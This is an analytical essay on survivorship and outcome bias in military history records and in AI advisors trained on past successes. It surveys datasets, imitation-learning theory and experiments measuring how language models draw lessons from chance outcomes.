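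The evidence from Wikipedia is fairly reassuring. Researchers compared versions of articles from before and after the events they describe, and found hindsight bias in articles on disasters but not on other events, such as elections. In a follow-up, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) found that the encyclopedia shows less hindsight bias than people judging on their own. But von der Beck also found that biased writers produce biased articles, and that reading such an article can increase a reader's bias. Accounts of military catastrophes may be more like the disaster articles, since readers want to know who should have seen the catastrophe coming, but this is a guess because these studies did not single out battles.

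Armed forces then select cases again for teaching. The Belfer Center's *A Martial Approach to Applied History*, an April 2026 essay by a US officer, describes how American officers learn from history by studying admired commanders, working through reading lists and going on "staff rides", guided visits to old battlefields. They also work on decision-forcing cases, in which they choose a course of action before the teacher reveals what happened. Withholding the outcome guards against outcome bias in the classroom, but the teacher still picked the case knowing how it ended. Routine after-action reports are less selective than these teaching cases.

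The essay does not count how many victories and defeats officers study, but its own examples show how easy it is to select only successes. To illustrate the value of mentors, it describes Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who taught Clausewitz, and Fox Conner, who guided the young Eisenhower. Many other officers must have mentored pupils who achieved little, and without those cases a reader cannot judge how much mentoring helps.

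### From paper to training text

A document that survives on paper must still be digitized before a model can learn from it. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) compares the digital British Newspaper Archive, as it stood in 2021, with trade directories from 1846 to 1920 that listed almost every British newspaper in print. The archive held close to 150 billion words but covered only about 20 percent of the titles ever printed.

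That fifth was politically skewed. For almost the whole period, Liberal papers made up about 10 percentage points more of the archive than of the press as a whole. Papers that called themselves Neutral or Independent were generally under-represented, by around 5 points, in part because early digitisation projects had targeted overtly political papers. Party papers had a motive to praise or condemn a government's wars, so the skew could affect how campaigns look in the archive, though the researchers did not examine war reporting. They could detect the skew only because the directories also listed papers that nobody had scanned, much as Wald could account for the missing bombers because he knew how many had departed.

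Online history also covers some periods and peoples much better than others. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) reports that 60 to 80 percent of the dates in articles on national histories, across 30 language editions, fall after 1800. Mentions peak at the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. This is partly because many nation states are young, and a planner may well prefer recent cases. But much of what a model can read about strategy therefore comes from a few very large wars.

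According to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), 27 percent of the languages with substantial numbers of speakers have a minimal presence in Wikipedia, scholarly archives and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. Many communities in sub-Saharan Africa passed on their knowledge orally for centuries. The fullest online account of a battle in a colonial war may therefore be in the colonisers' language, whichever side won.

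The language of a question may also affect which account a user receives. In *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) gave five models ten prompts about world politics. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, described Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement as "not entirely valid" in English and "reasonable" in Chinese. The difference could come from the original training text or from the developer's later adjustments. The test did not cover military history.

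Repetition then gives famous cases extra weight. Developers try to delete duplicate pages from training text, but retellings of Cannae in different words do not count as duplicates. How far this skews the text towards success is unknown, and there is no known published count of victories and defeats in a language model's training text. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) includes survivorship bias in its catalogue of biases in AI systems, but explains it with a hypothetical example about start-ups and does not measure it.

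Counting successful and failed plans in the historical record would be difficult because almost every victory is also somebody's defeat. A page on Cannae describes a success for Hannibal and a disaster for the Roman commanders. To be useful to a planner, the count would have to record whose decision each passage describes and whether that decision achieved its aim. It would also have to count events separately from pages. It could still miss failed plans, because a historian may describe an envelopment that collapsed in its first hour as an ordinary retreat, without mentioning what the commander had intended.

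### Do victors write history?

The winners of a war sometimes record their own defeats in detail. Rome won the Second Punic War and later destroyed Carthage, and no Carthaginian history of the war survives. The main surviving accounts, by Polybius, a Greek who lived in Rome, and Livy, a Roman, still describe Rome's worst defeat, at Cannae, in detail. At Isandlwana in 1879, a Zulu army destroyed a British force, and the Zulu victory is famous largely because the British wrote so much about it, leaving most of the written record.

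A larger comparison supports the same doubt. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, collected 16,058 Wikipedia articles in 20 languages on 2,542 battles fought since 1900. For each language, they calculated how often its own side had won. The figure was 61 percent for Japanese, 31 percent for Arabic and 32 percent for Vietnamese. Editors writing in Arabic and Vietnamese evidently cover many battles their side did not win.

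The outcome of a battle affects how editors describe it. Xia and Gomez-Zara translated the articles into English and scored the verbs by how much power they imply ("defeated", for example, gives power to its subject). The more often a language's own side had won, the more powerful that side appeared relative to its enemies, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This need not be bias, because an accurate account of a victory describes the winner defeating the loser. But languages still differed after the researchers accounted for outcomes and editing habits. Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles made their own side look stronger than English articles did, while Arabic and Vietnamese articles made it look weaker. Accounts were much alike in languages whose speakers had not fought.

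These results concern how editors describe battles that already have articles. They don't show which battles editors left out, and the researchers began from English Wikipedia's list of wars. The filter may favour drama or national importance more than victory. The two explanations agree about a dramatic victory, which everyone expects to be famous, so a test has to look at other cases:

| Kind of battle | If writers favour their own victories | If writers favour drama or importance |
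|---|---|---|
| Routine victory | Long accounts from the winner, short ones from the loser | Short accounts from both sides |
| Dramatic defeat | Short accounts from the loser | Long accounts from both sides |

A researcher could take every battle above a certain size from military records and compare how much coverage each gets in the winner's and the loser's language editions. Comparing two accounts of the same battle keeps its scale and date constant. The researcher would have to measure drama from facts such as the odds beforehand or the forces at stake, because people asked to rate it might give high marks to battles they had heard of.

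Writers' preference for daring stories doesn't distort the success rates people take from famous cases, as long as it applies equally to wins and losses. Suppose 100 daring raids produce 40 successes and 60 failures, while 100 routine operations produce 60 successes and 40 failures. If writers retell half of the successful raids and half of the failed ones, but a smaller share of the routine operations, readers find 20 successful raids and 30 failed ones. Raids then look more common than they are, but their success rate is still 40 percent.

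A preference for surprising results is more dangerous. Suppose writers retell half of the surprising results, meaning successful raids and failed routine operations, but only a quarter of the expected ones. Readers then find 20 successful raids and 15 failed ones, a success rate of 57 percent. For routine operations they find 15 successes and 20 failures, or 43 percent. Raids now appear to succeed more often than routine operations, although the record contains as many failures as successes. A training text with equal numbers of victories and defeats could therefore still mislead, as the invented battles did when writers preferred bold wins.

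### Collections that include failures

Some researchers list every case that meets a fixed definition, whether or not it is famous. The best-known such list is the Correlates of War project, which covers wars since 1816. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes its four categories: wars between states, wars within states, wars between a state and an outside group that is not a state, and wars in which no state takes part. The project counts one side's failure as much as the other's success.

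A fixed definition of war also leaves out relevant cases. The Expanded War Dataset, which the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch developed from the Correlates of War data, contains 570 wars from 1816 to 2007. According to *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), it includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and 64 of them have exactly that number, which suggests that many of the figures are rough estimates. The threshold excludes quick victories with few deaths, so a planner who wanted to know how often a sudden seizure of territory succeeds would miss the most successful attempts.

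Even enormous wars have gaps in their records. For the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, one of the deadliest conflicts in history, the Correlates of War data lists 85,000 Taiping battle deaths in the later phase and an unknown number in the first. Gleditsch's figures are consistent with these, but they are weak confirmation because his dataset was developed from the Correlates of War data.

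Analysts can test how much missing wars affect their conclusions. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) assumes that its sample omits many wars, especially small and early ones, so it deletes events at random and repeats the analysis. Deleting even 30 percent does not significantly change its conclusions about the very largest wars. Random deletion is a fair test when the gaps are unrelated to the quantity being studied. It is much less reassuring about success rates, because easy victories and abandoned attempts are probably missing more often than other cases.

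Lists of wars also contain little about plans. They may record who won, but not whether a commander tried an envelopment or how a government treated civilians. Somebody has to read about each case and code those features, so the more detailed collections are small. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this for 30 insurgencies of recent decades, including the majority, in which the government lost. Every winning government had followed more of the practices RAND classed as good than of the practices it classed as bad, and no losing government had. A study of the winners alone could have produced the same list of good practices, but it could not have shown that the losers used fewer of them.

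Such a clean split in only 30 cases is also somewhat suspicious. Fischhoff's experiment suggests that raters who know a government lost may judge its policy more harshly for that reason.

Some evidence from outside war suggests that records of failure can improve a model's predictions, just as they improve a historian's comparisons. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models trained mostly on positive scientific results may misjudge which lines of research are viable. It cites a 2025 experiment in which a language model's predictions became more accurate after researchers added failed chemical reactions to its training data. Those chemists had an advantage over military historians because laboratory researchers can record each attempt and its outcome before anyone knows whether the result will be worth writing about.

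## What a model learns from successes

An advisor that learns only from victories can still do slightly better than the average past commander if it learns from every victory, not just the celebrated ones.

Consider a model that copies winners in the simplest possible way. It looks at all the victories in one kind of situation and chooses each plan as often as the winners did. Let π(a) be the share of past commanders who chose plan a, and q(a) the chance of winning with it. Victories with plan a make up a fraction π(a)q(a) of all battles, so the model chooses plan a in proportion to π(a)q(a). Its win rate is

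Σπ(a)q(a)² / Σπ(a)q(a)

where Σ means adding up over all the plans. Past commanders won a fraction m = Σπ(a)q(a) of their battles. Subtracting m from the model's win rate gives

gain = (Σπ(a)q(a)² − m²) / m

The numerator is the variance of q, which measures how much the plans differ in their chances of winning. A variance cannot be negative, so the model never does worse than the average commander. If every plan works equally well, the model does only as well as the average commander.

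In the 1,000 invented battles, 480 of the 560 winners used cautious plans, so a model that learns from all the winners chooses caution about 86 percent of the time. A model that learns only from the 64 celebrated victories chooses it 37.5 percent of the time.

| Who chooses the plan | Share of bold plans | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past commanders | 20% | 56% |
| Model that copies all victories | 14% | 57.1% |
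| Model that copies celebrated victories | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Someone who always chooses caution | 0% | 60% |

Learning from all the successes therefore helps a little, while learning from the celebrated ones makes the model worse than the average commander.

The model in the table chooses each plan as often as the winners did. If it always chose the winners' most common plan instead, its win rate would rise to 60 percent after learning from all victories and fall to 40 percent after learning from celebrated ones.

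### How large the gain can be

AI developers routinely use this kind of imitation. They have a language model attempt a task repeatedly, then fine-tune it on the attempts that succeeded. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, even in tasks that involve a long series of decisions. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of q divided by m². In the 1,000 battles this is about 2 percent, and 2 percent of 56 is the gain of 1.1 points.

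The gain from copying successes can be tiny even when the better choice is easy to identify. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and another 50.5 percent, and past actors chose each equally often. Copying the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent. Anyone with enough data on both successes and failures could always choose the better option and reach 50.5 percent.

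Imitating successes helps much more when plans differ greatly, but the results can still fall far short of the best plan's if few people have tried it. Suppose 10 of 100 commanders use an excellent plan that wins 90 percent of the time, and the other 90 use a poor plan that wins 10 percent of the time. Each plan produces nine victories. A record of only the victories doesn't show that one plan was tried ten times and the other ninety, so a model that copies the winners chooses each plan half the time. It wins 50 percent of its battles, compared with 18 percent for the commanders overall and 90 percent for the excellent plan. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) includes an example with the same structure.

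A developer with a simulator can repeat the process by having the model fight new battles and training it on the wins. In the 1,000-battle example, the win rate would rise from 57.1 percent to 58.0, 58.6 and 59.1 over the next three rounds. Historians can't supply new battles, and training again on the same 560 victories would produce the same 57.1 percent. Russo also warns that the process can stall, because nothing ensures that the model keeps trying plans it now rarely chooses.

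### When fame stands in for success

Russo also shows that when developers select examples by a substitute for the real goal, the gain depends on how strongly the substitute separates the options and how well it agrees with the goal.

In the invented battles, a bold plan has a 20 percent chance of ending in a celebrated victory, and a cautious plan has a 3 percent chance. Relative to the respective averages, this gap is about 7.4 times as large as the gap in their chances of winning at all, and it favors the bold plan, which wins less often. The gain of 1.1 points therefore becomes a loss of 8.5 points, from 56 to 47.5 percent.

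A model trained on historical successes does learn something real from them. It wins a celebrated victory in 13.6 percent of its battles, compared with 6.4 percent for past commanders, but it also loses more battles overall than they did. A test that counted only famous successes would make the training appear to have more than doubled the model's skill.

The same problem affects a check that Russo recommends. When the examples are true successes, the amount training changes a model's choices approximately equals the relative gain, and developers can measure that change without running new trials. Training on celebrated victories would change the choices a lot, and a developer who mistook fame for success would read that change as a large improvement.

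Training a model only on the most decisive victories in war carries a similar risk. Russo imagines 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1, while one reliably scores about 0.9. Keeping only fairly high scores helps, because the reliable option nearly always passes the cutoff and the others often don't. But if the cutoff is near-perfect, it favours the erratic options, and the model ends up worse than the actors it copied.

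### Long campaigns and different aims

The calculation so far assumes that each commander makes one decision, that all of them face similar situations, and that the records contain every victory.

A lost campaign can contain good decisions. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls training language-model agents on successful runs a standard method, with the waste of unsuccessful runs as a major limitation. Its manual analysis of 20 runs found that at most 24 percent of the steps were mistakes, even in runs that failed. It proposes using another language model to judge each step, so that training can keep the sound parts of a failed run. A historian could likewise judge each of a general's decisions in a lost campaign, but this is much harder, and a judge who knows the outcome is prone to outcome bias.

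Copying whole successes also makes it hard to combine the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one commander crosses a river well but loses the battle beyond it, while another botches the crossing but fights well afterwards. Methods that estimate the value of each stage separately can combine the first crossing with the second battle. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that methods that learn from the final score of each run cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. They also give an example where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

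Commanders may also have had different goals. Suppose digging in keeps a ridge 60 percent of the time and attacking keeps it 40 percent of the time. Commanders with orders to hold the ridge dig in nine times out of ten, so they keep it 58 percent of the time. An equal number have orders to take a nearby town, and they attack nine times out of ten. Across both groups, half the commanders dig in and half attack. If the archive omits their orders, a model that copies everyone who kept the ridge digs in only 60 percent of the time and keeps it 52 percent of the time. That is better than the 50 percent average for all commanders but worse than the 58 percent for those ordered to hold the ridge.

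*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) identifies this problem in methods that label past behaviour with whatever goal it achieved. The paper shows that these methods first average the behaviour of actors with different goals and then favour the actions that worked. The averaging can reduce performance more than the selection improves it. In the paper's two-goal example, the result is about 13 percent worse than the original behaviour. Training a larger model or adding data does not help, because the averaging happens before the model learns anything.

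### When commanders gamble

Commanders choose their plans to suit the situation. Some gamble because they would probably lose otherwise. Others take risks because the enemy is already breaking and they could recover from a mistake. Statisticians call this confounding. The situation affects both the choice of plan and the result, so the plan can appear to cause a difference that the situation caused.

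Suppose commanders fight another 1,000 battles, half of them against an enemy who is already breaking and half against an evenly matched one.

| Situation | Victories with bold plans | Victories with cautious plans |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy already breaking | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Evenly matched | 10 of 50 (20%) | 225 of 450 (50%) |
| All battles | 330 of 450 (73%) | 315 of 550 (57%) |

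Caution works better in both situations. Bold plans still have the better overall record, because commanders mostly used them when they were already winning.

A model that learns from all 645 victories without information about the situation will choose boldness about half the time in every battle. It will win 59.8 percent of battles, while the commanders won 64.5 percent. The model does worse, even though the collection includes every victory, famous or not, because the commanders could see the state of the enemy. If the records describe the situation, the model can copy the winners in each kind of battle and win 65.5 percent.

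Adding the defeats does not solve this problem. A model that has data on all 1,000 battles but no information about the situation in each will calculate success rates of 73 percent for boldness and 57 percent for the alternative, and may always recommend boldness. That strategy would win 80 percent of the battles against a breaking enemy and 20 percent of the even ones, or 50 percent overall, which is worse than the model's result with the victories alone.

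Desperate gambles by cornered commanders have the opposite effect, and may lead the model to recommend caution to a commander whose only real chance is to attack. An advisor built on military history is probably subject to both distortions, and their net effect is hard to guess. It needs records that describe the situation as the commander saw it before choosing, but many popular accounts omit this or describe it in light of the outcome.

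### Asking a model for a high score

Some methods include failures in training but don't use them when giving advice. In return-conditioned learning, a model trains on records of complete runs, good and bad, each with its final score, or return. It learns to predict the next action from the current situation and the run's final score. The user then asks for a high score, and the model chooses actions that preceded high scores in the records. The best-known system of this kind is Decision Transformer, from 2021.

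Asking for a high score filters out the failures, much as a search for blockades that fell omits the ones that held. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the consequence with a small gambling problem in which past actors chose at random among three actions. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble averages −2.5 but pays 1 half the time, so it must lose about 6 the other half.

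Suppose a user asks for a score of 1. Among the runs that scored 1, two-thirds used the sure action and one-third used the gamble, because the gamble pays 1 half as often. The model copies these proportions, and its average score is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The user could have had 1 every time. More data only lets the model estimate the same misleading proportions more precisely.

Asking a model for a very high score can produce worse results than the past actors it learned from achieved. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a guaranteed score of 10 and a gamble that yields 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. If the user asks for 100, the model always gambles and averages 1. Past actors who chose each option equally often would have averaged 5.5. An officer who asks an advisor for a victory as complete as Cannae is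 making a similar request.

Paster and colleagues also prove that such requests are safe under one condition. The probability of any run depends on the actor's choices and on how the world responds. When a user requests a goal, the model reproduces the choices from runs that reached it, but the world responds as it normally does, without any luck those runs had. If knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the world responded to each action, the model's runs will follow the same pattern as the successful ones and will also reach the goal.

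Their theorem states that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. That seems too strong, because an actor can sometimes make up for bad luck. Suppose commanders usually respond correctly to dry weather and wrongly to rain, though a correct response always wins in both conditions. Most victories will come in dry weather, so the condition fails. But a model that copies the winners will respond correctly to both and always win. The practical warning still holds wherever no later decision can undo the bad luck, as in the gambling problem.

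Copying past successes is safe in deterministic tasks, where the same actions always have the same results. Russo notes that text generation is deterministic in this sense, since each new word is added to the words before it. A model that reproduces a correct proof will again have a correct proof, which helps explain why copying successes works well in mathematics. But a commander who repeats Hannibal's orders may get a different result, because the enemy may not react as the Romans did.

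### Separating decisions from luck

Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which sorts past runs into groups and replaces each run's score with its group's average. In the gambling problem, each group could contain all the runs that used one action. Lucky and unlucky gambles would then both get the gamble's average of −2.5, and only the sure action would get a 1. A user who asks for 1 would always get the sure action.

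Sorting runs into groups is harder when each run contains many decisions. ESPER trains one network to assign the groups and another to predict how the world will respond to each action. If knowing the group helps the second network predict, the group contains information about luck, and training adjusts the first network to remove it. The groups must also help predict the actors' choices, because otherwise ESPER could put every run into a single group.

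ESPER scored a perfect 1.0 in the gambling problem, while Decision Transformer's best average was about zero. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81 percent of games and Decision Transformer won 57 percent. Giving Decision Transformer twenty times as much data made no difference.

The repair has two requirements that are hard to meet in war. It needs the unsuccessful runs, because a group of only victories has a perfect average however bad the plan is. It also needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds to actions, and Paster and colleagues warn that the sorting may fail without one. For the game 2048, such a model can be learned from millions of recorded moves, but a few hundred battles with different weapons and enemies would provide much less to learn from.

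Yang and colleagues developed a different fix, which removes information about luck from the run descriptions that the model learns from. The system then generates several possible descriptions, estimates the average score each would lead to, and acts on the best one. They argue that ESPER can blend two very different plans with the same average score. For example, a model that learned to attack on either the left or the right might switch sides halfway through. Their method scored significantly better than Decision Transformer on tasks with a lot of randomness, but it too learns from complete sets of runs, including failures.

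These repairs have not changed the basic result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still states that asking for a high return favours actions that might produce an exceptional result over actions with a high average return. It adds that the method finds the best strategy only when the world is nearly deterministic or the user asks for the return that the best strategy would achieve. The second condition is awkward because a user who knew that return would already know a good deal about the best strategy.

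The question matters for language models because their training often includes a similar step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that adjusting a model with human preferences can be understood as conditioning on preferred outcomes. If the people who rate advice about past battles know how the battles ended, they may prefer the plans that happened to work, and the model would learn from their ratings to favor those plans even when they succeeded by luck.

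### Learning from failed runs

Adding failures to the examples that a model imitates can make the model perform worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 on a set of agent tasks before further training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs, and 0.421 after training on runs that had passed a quality filter. The small rise fits the modest gains that the formula predicts. The formula does not explain the large fall, because under it a model that copies a complete and representative set of its own runs should perform as it did before. Some other feature of the training must have caused the fall. An advisor needs training that identifies which examples are failures, so that it can compare them with the successes instead of copying both.

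*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) instead relabels failures as successes at other tasks. An agent that fails at one task may have completed a different one, so its run can serve as a correct example of that task. Human raters agreed with about 97 percent of the new labels on one set of web-browsing tasks.

Relabelling makes use of runs that developers would otherwise discard, but it removes the evidence that the original attempt failed. A relabelled military archive might list a failed assault as a successful diversion. That entry could help an officer planning a diversion, but an officer planning an assault would calculate her base rate without that defeat. Relabelling also mixes actors who had different aims, the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues identified.

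### What statistics can restore

No calculation can recover success rates from victories alone. Eighty bold victories could have come from 80 attempts or from 8,000. The list of victories is the same either way, so any method that uses only this list must give the same answer for a plan that always works and for one that works 1 percent of the time. Statistical corrections are useful when an analyst has more information, and different corrections require different information.

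Reweighting counts each case more heavily if similar cases are less likely to appear in the record. An analyst who reads a random tenth of the defeats and multiplies by ten, as in case control, is reweighting. The method is unbiased but can be imprecise when few cases survive. Suppose an archive has every victory from the original 1,000 battles but only a random 5 percent of the defeats. It should contain about 6 bold defeats, but by chance it could easily contain as few as 2 or as many as 11. The estimated success rate of bold plans would be 67 percent with 2 and 27 percent with 11. If the archive has no defeats at all, reweighting cannot correct the estimate because there are no defeats to multiply.

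Reweighting can also correct for the situation if the records include it. In the table of battles, half were against breaking enemies and half against evenly matched ones. Weighting the two kinds equally for each plan gives success rates of 50 percent for boldness and 70 percent for caution, which reverses the ranking from the misleading overall rates of 73 and 57 percent.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares training a model only on the top 10 percent of runs with training it on all runs but giving the better ones more weight. Weighting produced more consistent results because the model still learned from the weaker runs. This is a reason to keep recorded failures in the training data, but weighting does not correct for failures that nobody recorded.

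A selection model jointly describes what makes a plan succeed and what makes a case enter the record. The economist James Heckman developed the standard version in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. His method also uses data on people without jobs, such as their age and education. The military equivalent would be a list of all campaigns, with some outcomes missing.

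Ideally, the analyst also knows something that affects whether a case enters the record but not whether the plan succeeds. A later fire in one of two similar archives might qualify. The presence of a chronicler probably wouldn't, because chroniclers may prefer to travel with armies they expect to win. Wald had a list of all the attempts for his bombers. Without such a list, a selection model relies on assumptions about the missing cases, and the analyst can't use the data to test them.

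Bounds require the fewest assumptions. The analyst works out the highest and lowest success rates that fit the known facts, rather than estimating a single rate. Suppose she knows that commanders fought 1,000 battles and won 80 with bold plans and 480 with cautious ones, but knows nothing about the plans behind the 440 defeats. She can't tell which kind of plan did better, because the answer depends on how many of the defeats were bold. If all of them were, bold plans succeeded 15 percent of the time and cautious plans always succeeded. If all the defeats were cautious, bold plans always succeeded and cautious plans succeeded 52 percent of the time.

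Even a little information about the defeats can show which kind of plan succeeded more often. Bold plans make up one-seventh of the victories, so they did worse than cautious plans if they make up more than one-seventh of the defeats. The analyst only has to establish that at least 63 of the 440 defeats followed bold plans. If she can document 100, bold plans succeeded at most 44 percent of the time and cautious plans at least 58 percent. She would still need to compare similar situations before advising anyone to be cautious, but she could stop treating the famous victories as evidence that boldness usually works.

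## Experiments on luck and missing failures in AI models

Language models are far more complicated than a program that copies winners in fixed proportions, so formulas alone cannot show how much luck and missing failures distort their advice. Several experiments give partial answers by testing how models respond to chance outcomes and to evidence that lacks the failures, though none of them trained a model on military victories.

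### Lessons written after a chance outcome

An agent that keeps notes on its own runs may advise against a good decision that failed by chance, or may recommend a bad one that happened to succeed. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 models for both errors.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of how often each had worked. The better tools had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of recent runs and the worse ones in 50 to 70 percent. In one sample task, the better tool had worked 202 times out of 240 and the other 145 times. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only from 84.2 to 83.8 percent, so it would not be a reason to switch tools.

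A model first read an account of a run in which an agent had picked a tool and then succeeded or failed. Nakayashiki had assigned the outcome, so it was not evidence of whether the choice was good. The model then wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents that has separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and a single note, and named the tool it would use first next time. The note was sometimes the lesson and sometimes an irrelevant fact about the task. Across these and several other kinds of note, the models gave 90,084 usable answers.

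The table shows how often they named the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A chance failure had a clear effect through the lesson, while a lucky success had almost none. With the lesson, models named the worse tool 11.5 percentage points more often after the better tool failed than after it succeeded. With the irrelevant note, the difference was 0.3 points. Nakayashiki subtracts the second difference from the first to separate the lesson's influence from that of the outcome itself, which leaves 11.2 points for the lesson. The same calculation for lucky successes gives 0.2 points.

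If the two tools are 87 and 60 percent reliable, an 11-point shift toward the less reliable one lowers the chance of success on the next run by only about 3 points. A stored lesson could affect many later runs, but the experiment covered just one.

The lesson had this effect only when it came with news of the failure. In sessions that included the same lesson but reported that the better tool had just succeeded, the model named the worse tool 0.2 percent of the time. The experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice mattered or whether mentioning the failure twice was enough.

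Some of the lessons show how the mistake can arise. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should switch to the other backup tool when the first one fails, which is sensible within a single run. In the next session, the model applied this advice at the start of a new run, before anything had failed. Grok 4.7 titled one of its lessons "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone", which nearly amounts to advice to ignore the base rate. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, called one such failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the tool.

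ReasoningBank's wording may explain why bad luck had more influence than good luck. Its instruction for failed runs is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes a mistake. The scripts may also have contributed, because in them the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki did not test either explanation.

### The log that a reader of victories lacks

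In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in these tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool is still broken, so switching could be reasonable. Most of the overall effect comes from these cases, where the choice was not clearly wrong, although even there the lesson added no observations to those already in the session. Commanders usually face this more ambiguous situation. After a plan fails, nobody can assure them that the failure was an accident, because the enemy may have learned to counter the plan.

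Every session also included the full record of successes and failures for both tools, which an advisor that has read only about victories does not have. This makes the result for lucky successes less reassuring. The log showed which tool was worse, and the models evidently gave the log more weight than one good outcome. They might have behaved differently after reading fifty accounts of the worse tool succeeding, with no log to consult. Nakayashiki did not test sessions without the log.

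*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) suggests what models may assume when they have no record of events. It gave three models one-line accounts of people who had succeeded or failed, for example in a maths competition, and asked whether the cause was effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. Overall, the models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to difficulty or luck, though the smallest model leaned towards difficulty and luck for both. The study was about demographic bias and did not include generals, and its questions had no correct answers. Still, a model with this tendency and no record of events might well mistake a lucky victory for a skilful one.

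### Differences between models and two changed instructions

Models differed so much that the average of 11.6 percent describes few of them. With a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool, GPT-6.1 Sol and two of the Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, still chose that tool every time. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, switched to the worse one 13 and 8 times in 256 tasks. The other six were more susceptible:

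| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with a check on the decision | Lesson from a neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

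The two columns after the standard lesson show results under two changes to the lesson-writing instructions. One change added three sentences that asked the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This standard advice against outcome bias lowered the average across all 11 models from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. The other change used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, which lowered the average to 3.1 percent. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much.

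The test could not measure the possible harm from these changes. Every failure in it was due to chance, so a system that never learned from failure would have scored almost perfectly. In war, some failures show that a plan has stopped working, and an instruction that discourages changing plans could also keep a system from learning from those failures.

Nakayashiki also tried a note that ordered the agent, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, but lessons that gave reasons influenced both models. Developers who test only whether an advisor resists bad orders could therefore miss that a plausible explanation of a chance event can sway it.

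### Judging a trait from the good cases alone

The tool experiment included the failures, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested what models do when the figure for failures is missing. In the test, a manager has to pick the good options from a pool of good and bad ones. One version of the question might give the figures for both groups, with 93 percent of the good options and 92 percent of the bad ones having a certain trait, which makes the trait almost useless for telling them apart. The other version gives only the 93 percent, which is P(feature | success) without the figure for failures. The same gap makes toothbrushing look like a cause of business success.

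The model rates the importance of the trait from 1 to 7 in each version. Its score is the increase in the rating when the second figure is missing, divided by the larger of the two ratings. A model whose rating rises from 3 to 5 scores 0.4. Across 1,000 pairs of questions, the 20 models averaged 0.41, and random answers scored about zero.

Some of the most capable models of the time scored highest, with 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.79 for GPT-4o. The maximum is 0.86, for a rating that jumps from 1 to 7, so a model can reach 0.8 only if it rates the trait close to 1 when it has both figures. These models therefore correctly rated the trait as worthless when they could compare the groups, but rated it as important when they could not.

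A score near zero is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of −0.01 could mean that it always discounted the trait, or that it ignored the second figure and always called the trait important. The second explanation fits the Llama models, whose scores rose from about 0.1 for the two smallest to 0.82 for the largest, but the published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

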